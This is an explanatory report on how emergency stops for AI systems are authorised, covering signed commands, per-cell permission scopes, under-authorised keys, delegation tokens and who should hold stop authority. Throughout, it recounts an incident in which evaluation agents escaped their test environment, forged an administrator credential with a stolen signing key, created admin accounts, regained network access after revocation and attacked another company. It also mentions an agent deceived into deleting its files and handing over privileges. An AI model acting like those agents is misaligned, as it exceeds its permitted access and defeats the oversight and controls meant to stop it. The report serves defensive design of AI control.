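# Who may invoke an AI emergency stop: signed commands, authority scopes and keys that are valid but under-authorised

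## What a signed stop command proves, and what it does not

An emergency stop for an AI system halts the running system, or cuts off what it needs to keep acting, outside the normal process of change. The idea comes from industrial control. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on testing AI kill switches, traces it to emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. All of these are external to the process they halt and work without its help. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI explains in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that one big switch in a factory shuts off every machine. A large AI system runs across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

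A stop command has to travel over a network from a monitoring program or a person at a console to the machines that should stop. Operators commonly divide a large deployment into cells. A cell is one isolated copy or partition, such as a cluster of machines or a geographical region, and it applies its own rules about whose commands to carry out. The isolation is meant to keep a fault or an intruder in one cell from spreading to the rest. It also means that each cell decides separately whether to obey an order to stop the whole system, and there may be dozens or hundreds of cells.

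IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to trigger the switch when AI is part of a company's software. Whatever the answer, it takes effect only in cells where somebody has entered it in the permission rules. Whether the model would comply with a stop or try to get round it is a separate question, which researchers discuss as corrigibility.

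### Who sent this, and may they do it?

Anyone who can reach a cell over the network can send it the word "stop", so operators use signed commands to tell genuine orders from forged ones. The sender holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and each cell holds a matching public key. The sender's software uses the private key and the exact text of the command to compute another number, called the signature. The cell checks the signature against the text and the public key. The check fails if someone alters even one character on the way, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

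Checking the signature on a stop command is authentication, and it shows which key signed the text. Authorisation determines whether the holder of that key may give this command to this target. A bank clerk can recognise the signature on a cheque with certainty and still refuse to pay, because the signer has no power over that account. The same distinction appears in law. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares the halting provisions of statutes, standards and company policies, lists the authority that may halt a system in one column and the target of the stop in another.

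Even as authentication, a valid signature proves only that the right key was used, not that whoever used it was entitled to. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents (AI models that act through software tools) had broken out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had also obtained a signing key for an internal software store and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the store accepted because the signature was valid.

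AI agents can do damage without breaking in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes them as already inside, "operating with legitimate credentials", and emphasises what they are authorised to do at each step. Its concern is that a valid key can let an agent do more than anyone intended. A responder in an emergency can have the opposite problem, because a valid key may not grant enough authority.

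### What a cell checks

Suppose a cell receives a command to suspend the workload "research-agents", with key K, issue time 14:02:10 and serial number 8841. A careful design requires six checks before the command takes effect, though their order can vary.

1. Signature. The cell tests the signature with the public keys that it trusts. If nobody ever installed the public half of K in this cell, a perfectly good command fails here.
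2. Freshness. An eavesdropper can record a signed command and send it again next week, and the signature will still verify, because the text is the same. Engineers call this a replay. A replayed "stop" causes an outage. A replayed "resume" can undo a stop in the middle of an emergency, which is worse. The cell therefore looks for a recent time stamp and a serial number that it has not seen before. Strictness has a price, though: a cell with a slow clock, or one that has been offline for ten minutes, may discard a genuine stop as stale.
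3. Identity of the key. The cell looks up whose key this is and what role the holder has, and whether the key has expired or an administrator has revoked it.
4. Action. May this key suspend a workload? Permission to suspend does not imply permission to delete, and permission to read the logs implies neither.
5. Target. May it do so to this workload, in this cell? The check only makes sense if the target has a name of its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a distinct identity for each agent, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If fifty agents share one account, a command against that account hits all of them or none.
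6. Local policy. The cell may have further rules: a second approver for anything in live service, an exemption for a hospital, a freeze on changes during a migration.

In moloch_core, a small open-source library, the global pause command in *emergency.rs* carries a list of exempt agents, which pass the pause check and continue acting. The same file requires every record of an emergency action to name an initiator. It doesn't check whether the initiator had the right to act, although another part of the library might. The recorded name is useful to a later inquiry, but it doesn't keep an unauthorised command out or help an authorised one get through.

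The six checks reduce to a short rule. Let $m$ be a command signed with key $k$, asking for action $a$ on target $t$, and let $A_c$ be the list of combinations that cell $c$ allows once it has looked up the key and applied its local policy. Then

$$c \text{ carries out } m \iff \text{the signature verifies AND } m \text{ is fresh AND } (k,a,t)\in A_c.$$

The authority scope of key $k$ is the set of combinations in which it appears. The trouble is that the list of permissions, $A_c$, can differ from one cell to the next, while the mathematics of the signature is the same in every cell.

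Let $R$ be the set of cells where the system is running, and $S(k)$ the set of cells that allow key $k$ to stop it. The key is under-authorised if $R$ contains a cell outside $S(k)$. It is valid but under-authorised if every cell also accepts its signature as genuine.

Under this definition, under-authorisation depends on both the key and the deployment, so it can arise even if nobody changes the key. If engineers open a new cell and forget one line of its permissions, a key that used to be sufficient no longer is. Applying the definition also requires knowing what $R$ is. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says of AI in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. This is hard even inside one company. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that all workloads of the model family behind the incident were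 shut down. On July 29, the company shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had little traffic and which it had identified only after that report. OpenAI does not attribute this to a missing permission, and it seems more like a gap in the inventory. An outside observer could not easily tell the two faults apart, because in both cases something is still running after the stop order has been sent.

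### Forty cells

Suppose a company runs an agent service in 40 cells. The engineer on duty signs a stop command, and all 40 cells verify the signature. In 37 of them, the policy allows the engineer's key to stop the service, and the service halts. The other three reject the command because the company built them from a template that predates the engineer's role. The console shows "command accepted" even though the service is still running in those three cells.

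The report is true only in the narrow sense that the gateway behind the console checked the signature and passed the command on. Meanwhile, three local logs each contain the words "permission denied", but probably nobody is reading them during the emergency.

Three cells in 40 is 7.5 per cent of capacity. If the emergency is an overload, the engineer has as good as solved it. If it is an agent sending stolen credentials to an outside server, one cell is enough, and the remaining three may even take over the work of the others should the company's traffic router send new jobs to whichever cells still answer. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns of this situation in business software, where "a quiet dashboard" suggests that a problem is over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers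 from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put verification among the questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order has to answer. In the example the answer would be a console that starts from the list of cells where the service runs and shows 37 halted, 3 refused. (Drills and permission checks can find the three beforehand.)

How likely is such a gap? Suppose that each cell's policy is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 40 are right is

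$$0.99^{40}\approx 0.67,$$

so about one time in three at least one cell will refuse. With 200 cells the figure falls to 0.13. To be 99 per cent sure of all 40, the company would need each policy to be right with probability of about 0.99975, or roughly one error in 4,000.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for most companies, because engineers usually copy a template rather than write 40 policies by hand. If all 40 cells share one template, and that template is right with probability 0.99, then the chance of a complete stop is also 0.99. If the template is wrong, however, all 40 cells reject the command. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that every policy is right lies between 0.60 and 0.99. The expected number of faulty cells is 0.4 in every case, but dependence changes how likely the faults are to occur together.

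The bunching can help engineers diagnose the errors. If each cell independently had a one in a hundred chance of error, three or more refusals among 40 cells would occur less than one time in a hundred. An engineer who sees three should suspect a common cause, such as the old template, and look for other systems built from it.

### Four ways to stop, and four permissions

In practice, "stop" covers at least four actions, which this report has so far treated as one, and each can need its own permission.

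An operator can stop the model's output. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's instructions, and the two often run in different places under different owners. If the servers that run the model stop responding, the agent cannot choose a next step, but a script it has already launched keeps running. Permission to stop the output belongs to whoever runs those servers, often an outside provider. As the Gulf News piece points out, that provider does not control copies of the model that others run independently.

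Stopping the process means ending the agent's program. This takes rights in the cluster where the program runs, and usually rights over the scheduler as well, since many schedulers automatically restart programs that end. Stopping the process does not cancel anything the agent has already sent, so if the agent has passed a payment instruction to another system, the payment may still go through.

Revoking credentials leaves the program running but removes the keys and tokens it uses to reach other systems. Commercial "kill switches" rely on this method. Fortune (2026) describes a stage demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which one button revoked an agent's permissions. Axios reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent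 needs. A known weakness of the method is that an agent may find a route that needs no credentials. According to OpenAI's timeline of its July incident, the company revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access on July 8, but the agents regained internet access the same day through the service the company had just rebuilt.

The last option is to cut the network, which leaves the process running but unable to reach anything beyond the cut. Firewall rules and cloud networks usually belong to yet another team. This can be easy where one company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says in Hall's article. Cutting the electricity may not stop the system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. They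 also object, fairly, that current policy proposals dwell on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Real stops combine these actions. According to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC advises that "pulling the plug" may take more than ending the agent's process, and that operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and break its link to the model. On July 20, responders at OpenAI halted the evaluation, shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and at first blocked all outbound network access from the affected research workloads. Five days later, the company stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the model involved. An engineer authorised to take one of these actions may not be authorised to take the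 others. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control at each level the "intervention owner", and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

If a complete stop needs all four actions in each of the 40 cells, 160 permissions have to be right. If each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is about 0.20. If any one of the four actions is enough to stop a cell, the probability that at least one cell has all four permissions wrong is below one in a million. The second figure depends much more on independence than the first, because a person who forgot one permission in a cell may well have forgotten the others there. Even so, it matters a great deal whether the actions can substitute for each other or each covers something the others miss, and that depends on the emergency.

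### The opposite fault

The company in the example could prevent the three refusals in an afternoon by giving every engineer administrator rights in every cell. But the keys would then be over-authorised, permitting more than their holders' work requires, and each additional key would add to the risk of misuse. If 40 engineers hold such keys, and each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of losing control of theirs in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.33. Turner reports that the NCSC likewise wants each agent to hold only the permissions its task requires. It counts every credential within an agent's reach as part of the "blast radius", the damage that can follow if the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

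A missing permission causes no trouble until someone needs it, and a surplus permission causes none until someone abuses it. Break-glass access, a prepared and logged way to exceed normal permissions in an emergency, is one attempt to provide extra permissions without the risk of leaving them in place. The rule for a cell suggests another approach, because it lists the action separately from the target. A key can then be allowed to stop the service in all 40 cells and do nothing else. A thief with that key can cause an outage everywhere but can't read any customer's data.

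## The view that anyone who sees danger may stop the system

A key that can stop a service in every cell and do nothing else is fairly safe to hand out, so an operator has to decide how many people should hold one. The broadest policy is to give one to everyone who might see the danger. The argument for this policy is that the first person to notice trouble is usually whoever happens to be watching, and harm continues while that person asks for permission. It doesn't require junior staff to have better judgment than senior staff. Suppose a technician sees an agent copying customer records at 3 a.m. and has to wake a manager, who has to wake a director. The agent may keep copying for another half hour, and the manager or director can refuse to stop it despite knowing less than the technician about what is on the screen.

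*The Law of Stop* gives the example of an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child can see the smoke but lacks the permissions required for a stop. A mechanical switch on the oven would solve the problem, because it would work for anyone who could reach it.

### Four open stops

The emergency stop button on an escalator is the simplest precedent. The hazard is visible, pressing the button takes no expertise or permission, and stopping is generally safe. In June 2026, loose clothing trapped a person on an escalator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Passers-by pressed the button and responders freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

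On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a fault pulls the andon cord. The pull lights up a signal board and summons a team leader, while the line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work station. If the leader has dealt with the fault by then, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise that section of the line halts. Any worker can therefore trigger a stop that will happen unless someone intervenes.

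Hazardous industries have stop-work authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a United Steelworkers union publication, defines it as workers' right to stop unsafe work and processes until someone has thoroughly investigated the potential hazard and dealt with it. The American Petroleum Institute's *Stop Work Authority* presents it more as a duty, saying that workers should stop if they think conditions or behaviour are unsafe. *Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016) describes a superintendent, Anthony Gonzales, whose crew smelled gas as they were about to weld inside a Texas plant. Monitors confirmed a leak three to four feet away. The plant's staff laid a wet blanket over it and called it safe, but Gonzales still refused to let his six people work.

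He was stopping his own crew's welding, which is a much smaller step than shutting down a plant. Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order. This is because a refinery holds material under heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

Railways have sometimes let people who see danger stop a train and sometimes left the decision to the driver. *The Law of Stop* describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction carried detonators, small charges that a passing wheel set off. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed with caution, and if no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. On current British trains,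 the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

In these cases, the button does less by itself where stopping is more dangerous. The escalator halts, but the refinery worker makes a recommendation and the passenger in a tunnel sends a message. Anyone who defends open authority over AI systems therefore has to say which of these cases a given system resembles. A laboratory test run is close to the escalator, since pausing it mostly causes delay, while a model that schedules a hospital's operating theatres is closer to the refinery.

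### Having the right and using it

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button was nearby, and anyone was allowed to press it. Nobody did until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

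Indifference doesn't fully explain this. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so at least some people recognised the emergency and tried something other than the button. *The Law of Stop* also cites a study of street cameras in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator caught another rider's clothing in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead stopped it and that the rider escaped with a hand injury. The campaign is the obvious explanation, but two incidents are too few to show that it made the difference.

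*Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2010 online workplace survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, about two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. Respondents reported seeing three unsafe acts a week on average and intervening in 1.2 of them, or 39 per cent. For acts that they also wrote up under a company observation programme, the figure was 62 per cent. Four in five interventions changed the behaviour at once, so workers immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw. Lack of permission hardly explains why they did not intervene more often. *Recognizing inhibiting forces can help employees intervene in unsafe acts* (Maldonado, 2014) reports that Ron Ragain told a 2014 conference that 97 per cent of respondents had said they had authority to stop work.

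The respondents described their own conduct from memory, and the firm that ran the survey has an interest in the subject because it trains people to intervene. An "intervention" could also be a word with a colleague, so the survey doesn't measure how often workers formally stop a job. Still, people tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, and if they did so here, the true rate is lower than 39 per cent.

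A low individual rate would matter less if witnesses acted independently. With five witnesses who each step in with probability 0.39, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.39)^5\approx 0.92.$$

This is the best mathematical argument for giving many people the button, but the bystander effect weakens it. Ragain writes that the larger the group, the less likely any one member is to speak up, unless the group is close-knit. He also lists deference to authority and pressure to keep production going among the forces that keep workers quiet. When the survey asked why people held back, a quarter said the other person would become angry or defensive, and a fifth said speaking up would make no difference.

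Training and a clear mandate don't remove the problem either. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and pilots have the controls to do it, but *The Law of Stop* cites a finding that they abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Another reminder that they may do so seems insufficient, and aviation has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

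### The advice of June 27

OpenAI's July incident began with a decision not to stop an evaluation run. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the company's research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | After a second alert, responders take a compromised internal service offline. |
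| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party. |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation entirely. |
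| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

Two weeks passed between the advice and the start of the intrusion, and 22 days between the advice and the stop. The record does not show that a wider right to stop would have prevented the incident. Nobody is known to have wanted a stop on June 27 and lacked the authority for one. The people on call looked at the evidence and judged that the run could go on. A stop that day might also have only delayed the incident, because the company intervened on July 5 and had the evaluations running again two days later, and the agents then got out through a different flaw. The benefit of an earlier stop would have depended on what investigators found during the pause.

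The episode supports the first premise of the open-authority view fairly well, though. Around May 26, a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents doing things that the company disallowed. In early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not appreciate how significant the agents' behavior was. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed in May could have stopped a run, or whether anyone on it considered doing so. It does concede that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

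### Thirty minutes to show that the alert is false

OpenAI's report describes a new rule for such alerts. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something of concern, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. A paged responder may end the experiment immediately. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek describes the pause as required. It also reports that, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring standards are mandatory for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the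 monitored models.

The new rule changes what happens when responders can't tell whether an alert is real. On June 27, anyone who wanted to stop the run would have had to give the on-call staff a persuasive reason, and without one the run continued. Under the new rule, the people who want to continue must give the reason. Suppose that monitors raise 100 severe alerts in a year, and that after half an hour responders have confirmed 10 as real, dismissed 60 as false and remain unsure about 30. They would stop 10 runs if stopping required proof of danger, but pause 40 if continuing required proof of safety. If 3 of the 30 unclear alerts turned out to be real, 3 of the 30 additional pauses would have been necessary and 27 unnecessary.

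The rule also changes who gains from delay. If the person who wants to stop the run must justify stopping it, the run continues during the investigation, and a research team with a deadline has little reason to hurry. Putting the burden on those who want to continue gives the team a strong reason to find out quickly what the alert means. The andon cord works the same way, as did the 1898 rule that made silence after a detonator a danger signal.

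Whether the rule would have changed the advice of June 27 depends on what "false positive" means. The alert that day was accurate because the agents were doing what the tool had flagged, so the rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But responders had attributed the alert to a known evaluation, and a tired engineer could easily treat an explained alert as a false one. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but someone would still have had to interpret the page correctly.

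The rule is also narrower than the open-authority view. It binds the teams that OpenAI pages, and a monitor starts the 30-minute clock. OpenAI says it will also escalate what employees notice, but it does not say that an employee's report starts the same clock. A defender of open authority would want the report to start it. The team in May could then have forced a pause without persuading anyone first.

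### Careless and malicious stops

The usual objection is that a button open to everyone attracts people who shouldn't press it. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing was caught in it. A similar problem arises with AI agents. *The Law of Stop* recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

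People who hold this view reply that the operator should limit what the button does. The stranger's order combined a stop with a deletion and a transfer of power, and only the stop should be available to everyone. A key for general use could suspend one run, preserve its state and leave everything else alone, so a mistaken press would only interrupt that run. Restarting can be a separate power that fewer people hold.

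A further safeguard would be to let the pause lapse unless a responder confirms it. This would help against pranks, but it would undo much of the benefit of the 30-minute rule, because the run resumes if nobody answers. If the pause instead lasts until someone clears it, a malicious employee could hold up work all night. That risk seems clearly the better one to accept for a test run, but it may not be for a live service with many dependants.

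The other half of the reply concerns the person who triggers the stop. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* advises employers to investigate after every stop and thank the worker who called it, and mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. London's railway byelaws punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". This depends on what the person had reason to believe, so the byelaws do not punish someone who stops a train over a smell of burning that turns out to be harmless.

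When anyone in a shop can press an escalator's stop button and walk off, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did it. A signed stop command identifies the key that issued it, so an operator can keep access wide and still find a prankster. But the signature also puts an honest junior employee's name on an expensive mistake, and some will hesitate for that reason, given what Ragain and colleagues found about fear of other people's anger. If an operator records names without promising protection, few people might use the stop even though everyone is allowed to.

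This view also has to specify who counts as "anyone". Only people standing next to an escalator can press its stop button, which limits mischief and makes it likely that they can see what is wrong. A network has no equivalent of standing nearby. Staff who can see a system's logs are a reasonable substitute, but they are not always the first to see the harm. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own side without knowing where it came from, so it could not have asked OpenAI to halt the agents until the two companies compared their evidence on July 20.

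## The view that each caller may stop only what it is responsible for

A company can avoid the question of who counts as "anyone" by tying the right to stop to responsibility. Each team then holds a caller-scoped key, which can stop only what its holder owns or runs. The engineers responsible for a group of research agents can suspend that group at any hour without asking permission, but they can't stop the payments team's agents, even if they are reading the payments logs. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security offered a practical version of this view to IT Brew. He thinks a universal switch is close to impossible, and he advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out with ordinary security measures.

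This view is based on the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit.

Suppose 20 teams each run one group of agents and hold one stop key. If each key can stop only its own team's group, a thief who steals one key can halt one group instead of all 20, and an engineer who types the wrong group name gets a refusal instead of causing an outage in another department.

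A signature already shows which key issued a stop. With narrow keys, the holder is also responsible for the agents it stops, so the same team suffers the effects of a bad decision and investigates it. People may also be more willing to use a narrow key, because fear of other people's anger keeps many workers from intervening, and a team that suspends its own agents interrupts less of anyone else's work. MuleSoft, which sells a stop tool, argues that operators hesitate when a signal is ambiguous and that a small, reversible stop makes it rational to act early. This is plausible, but MuleSoft offers no data for it. Narrow keys could also make people less willing to issue a stop, because the team that owns the agents usually has the deadline that a stop could make it miss.

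### Writing the scope into the command

Engineers often write such limits into a token, a short signed text made up of named fields. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, an internet standard, defines fields for the issuer, the subject, the audience (the recipients for whom the token is meant), the issue and expiry times, and a unique identifier that helps a recipient detect replays. The standard has no field for the action or the resource. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, supply both as an extension to OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another. A stop order for one group of agents might then look like this, with the signature left out:

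```
{
  "iss": "https://keys.example.com",
  "sub": "research-team/engineer-on-duty",
  "aud": ["cell-07", "cell-08"],
  "iat": 1791381730,
  "exp": 1791382030,
  "jti": "8841",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agent_control",
    "actions": ["suspend"],
    "identifier": "research-agents"
  }]
}
```

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The order was issued at 14:02:10 UTC on October 7, 2026, and expires five minutes later. Cell-07 is named in the audience field, so it suspends the group if its local policy allows it.

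Suppose that the research agents also run in cell-12, which receives the same order. The signature verifies, because cell-12 trusts the same issuer, and the order has not expired. But the audience field lists only cell-07 and cell-08, and the standard requires any recipient that the field does not name to reject the token. Cell-12 therefore rejects the order before consulting its local policy, which would have let this engineer suspend these agents. The agents keep running there, although the engineer did nothing wrong at 14:02. A script may have compiled the audience list a week before colleagues opened cell-12.

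It may be better to set a token's audience to a shared name, such as "research-agent-cells", that every cell hosting these agents accepts than to leave the audience out. The field is optional, and a token without it can work in every cell that trusts the issuer, even if the token is stolen. Jones leaves the interpretation of audience values to the application, so the standard permits a shared name. Engineers opening a new cell would then have to configure one name in that cell but would not have to change the scripts that write stop orders.

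Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default. They argued that if somebody forgets to grant a permission, the resulting refusal is safe because people will notice it quickly. That is true of a file that staff open every morning, but an emergency stop may go unused for a year, so a missing permission may go unnoticed for that long, and refusing a stop is not safe. They did warn against treating their principles as absolute rules.

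The other fields can also change what a stop reaches. Under the token standard, a recipient ignores any field it does not recognise unless its application requires otherwise. A cell with old software might therefore skip "authorization_details" and treat the token as valid with no limit on the action. If a cell does recognise the field, a token that lists two actions and two locations covers all four combinations, so an operator who wants to allow "suspend" in one region and only "read status" in another has to write two entries.

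Lodderstedt and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to compare two grants, because the meaning of each value depends on the service. For example, "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. A company therefore has to write its own rule, for each type of target, on whether its engineers' permission to "terminate" covers an order to "suspend". This makes it hard to buy a general tool that finds every under-authorised key.

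### A console that lends out its own authority

Many engineers will send their stop orders through a central console, which can let them stop systems they are not responsible for if those systems check only the console's authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how a similar fault destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there collected usage statistics and had permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put debugging output, and when one user gave it the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote that file. The user had no right to write to it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

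Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because a user might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. His solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have caused the damage. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

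A stop console is a confused deputy if it signs every order with its own broad key. When a research engineer with no authority over the payments agents asks it to suspend them, the cells recognise the console's key and the payments stop. Chains of AI agents can have the same fault. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a sub-agent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the program it runs in but not the user who asked for the work.

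The fix is for the console to pass on the engineer's own token, so that each cell checks the engineer's authority. But this can expose missing permissions that went unnoticed while the console used its own key. Suppose the console in the earlier example of 40 cells had always used its own key. Every stop would have worked, even in the three cells where the engineer's role was not defined. If the console were then fixed after a security review, the engineer's next stop would fail in those three cells. Anyone who repairs a confused deputy should therefore test the callers' permissions before switching over.

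### Why a delegated key can only get weaker

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from a keyed hash $H$, a function that turns a key and a text into a number. Nobody can compute that number without the key or work back from it to the key. The issuing service keeps a secret key $K$ and gives the token a random identifier $m_0$. Each restriction $m_i$ then changes the signature:

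$$s_0=H(K,m_0),\qquad s_i=H(s_{i-1},m_i).$$

To add restriction $m_1$, a holder computes $s_1$ and passes on $m_0$, $m_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The service knows $K$, so it can recompute the chain and check that the last number matches $s_1$. The recipient can add $m_2$ in the same way but can't remove $m_1$, because that would require $s_0$. In one of the paper's examples, a storage service gives a web forum access to read and write data blocks 100 to 500, and the forum derives a token that only lets a user read block 235.

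In the case of an emergency stop, the platform team might hold a macaroon that can suspend any agent group in 40 cells. It gives a regional manager a copy limited to cells 1 to 20. The manager gives the engineer on duty a further copy, limited to research agents. The engineer restricts it to night hours and loads it into an automatic responder. Each of them has acted sensibly, but all the restrictions apply at once. If the research agents misbehave in cell 31, or in cell 5 at noon, the responder's order fails even though its credential is genuine.

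If $A_0$ is the original scope and $C_i$ is the set of commands that restriction $i$ allows, the last holder's scope is

$$A_n=A_0\cap C_1\cap C_2\cap\dots\cap C_n.$$

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the corresponding result for agents that delegate work to one another, namely that authority can only decrease along the chain. The losses compound, so if each of four hand-overs independently leaves out a tenth of the cells that a later stop will need, the last holder will on average reach about 66 per cent of them.

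Recent designs for AI agents apply the rule strictly. *AgentCap* (2026) treats a request to widen authority as malformed, so no policy can approve it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares a new grant with its parent on five properties, including its purpose and the operations it permits. The new grant may not exceed its parent on any of them, and it must always allow fewer further delegations. A manager could still give a deputy the full power to stop, but the deputy could pass it on fewer times.

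These rules are worth having because they prevent a sub-agent from giving itself power. But they also mean that the last holder cannot repair a gap during an emergency and has to ask somebody further up the chain. Without such rules, sub-agents may hold far more authority than their task requires. For example, OAuth token exchange can record who delegated to whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it does not itself compute a narrower grant at each step.

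Macaroons are also hard to use for a stop that must reach many cells, because verifying a macaroon takes the secret key of the service that issued it. Forty cells would either have to share one secret key, which an intruder could steal from any of them, or each issue their own macaroon, and a responder might lack one of the 40. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this problem. A company can also have a central server issue every narrower token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that this simplifies revocation but adds delay. The server may also be down in an emergency.

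### Revoking a whole chain of agents

Delegation chains also help someone who wants to stop everything below a certain point. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person. An agent that delegates work to sub-agents gives them credentials derived from its own. Each agent acts through a checkpoint, called a legal interlock, which allows an act, refuses it or refers it to a human.

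When the responsible person revokes the agent at the head of a chain, the control software pushes the revocation to that agent's interlock, which blocks every further act that the system governs. All derived credentials become invalid, so the sub-agents lose their authority without separate orders. The software also sends the revocation to the interlocks of outside parties that deal with the agents, and the registry records it afterwards.

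Derived credentials remove one common cause of under-authorisation, forgetting to add an entry to a permission list. A caller can stop a new sub-agent as soon as it starts work, because the sub-agent's authority depends on the credential above it. As the system grows, the stop still covers exactly the agents the caller is responsible for.

However, revocation only affects credentials in the chain. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a copy of an agent made outside the rules holds no derived credential, so revocation does not stop it. Other parties can refuse to deal with such a copy, but only if they refuse all unregistered agents. In July, revoking the original credentials of OpenAI's agents would have disabled the administrator accounts the agents had created only if the systems that issued those accounts had tied them to the same chain.

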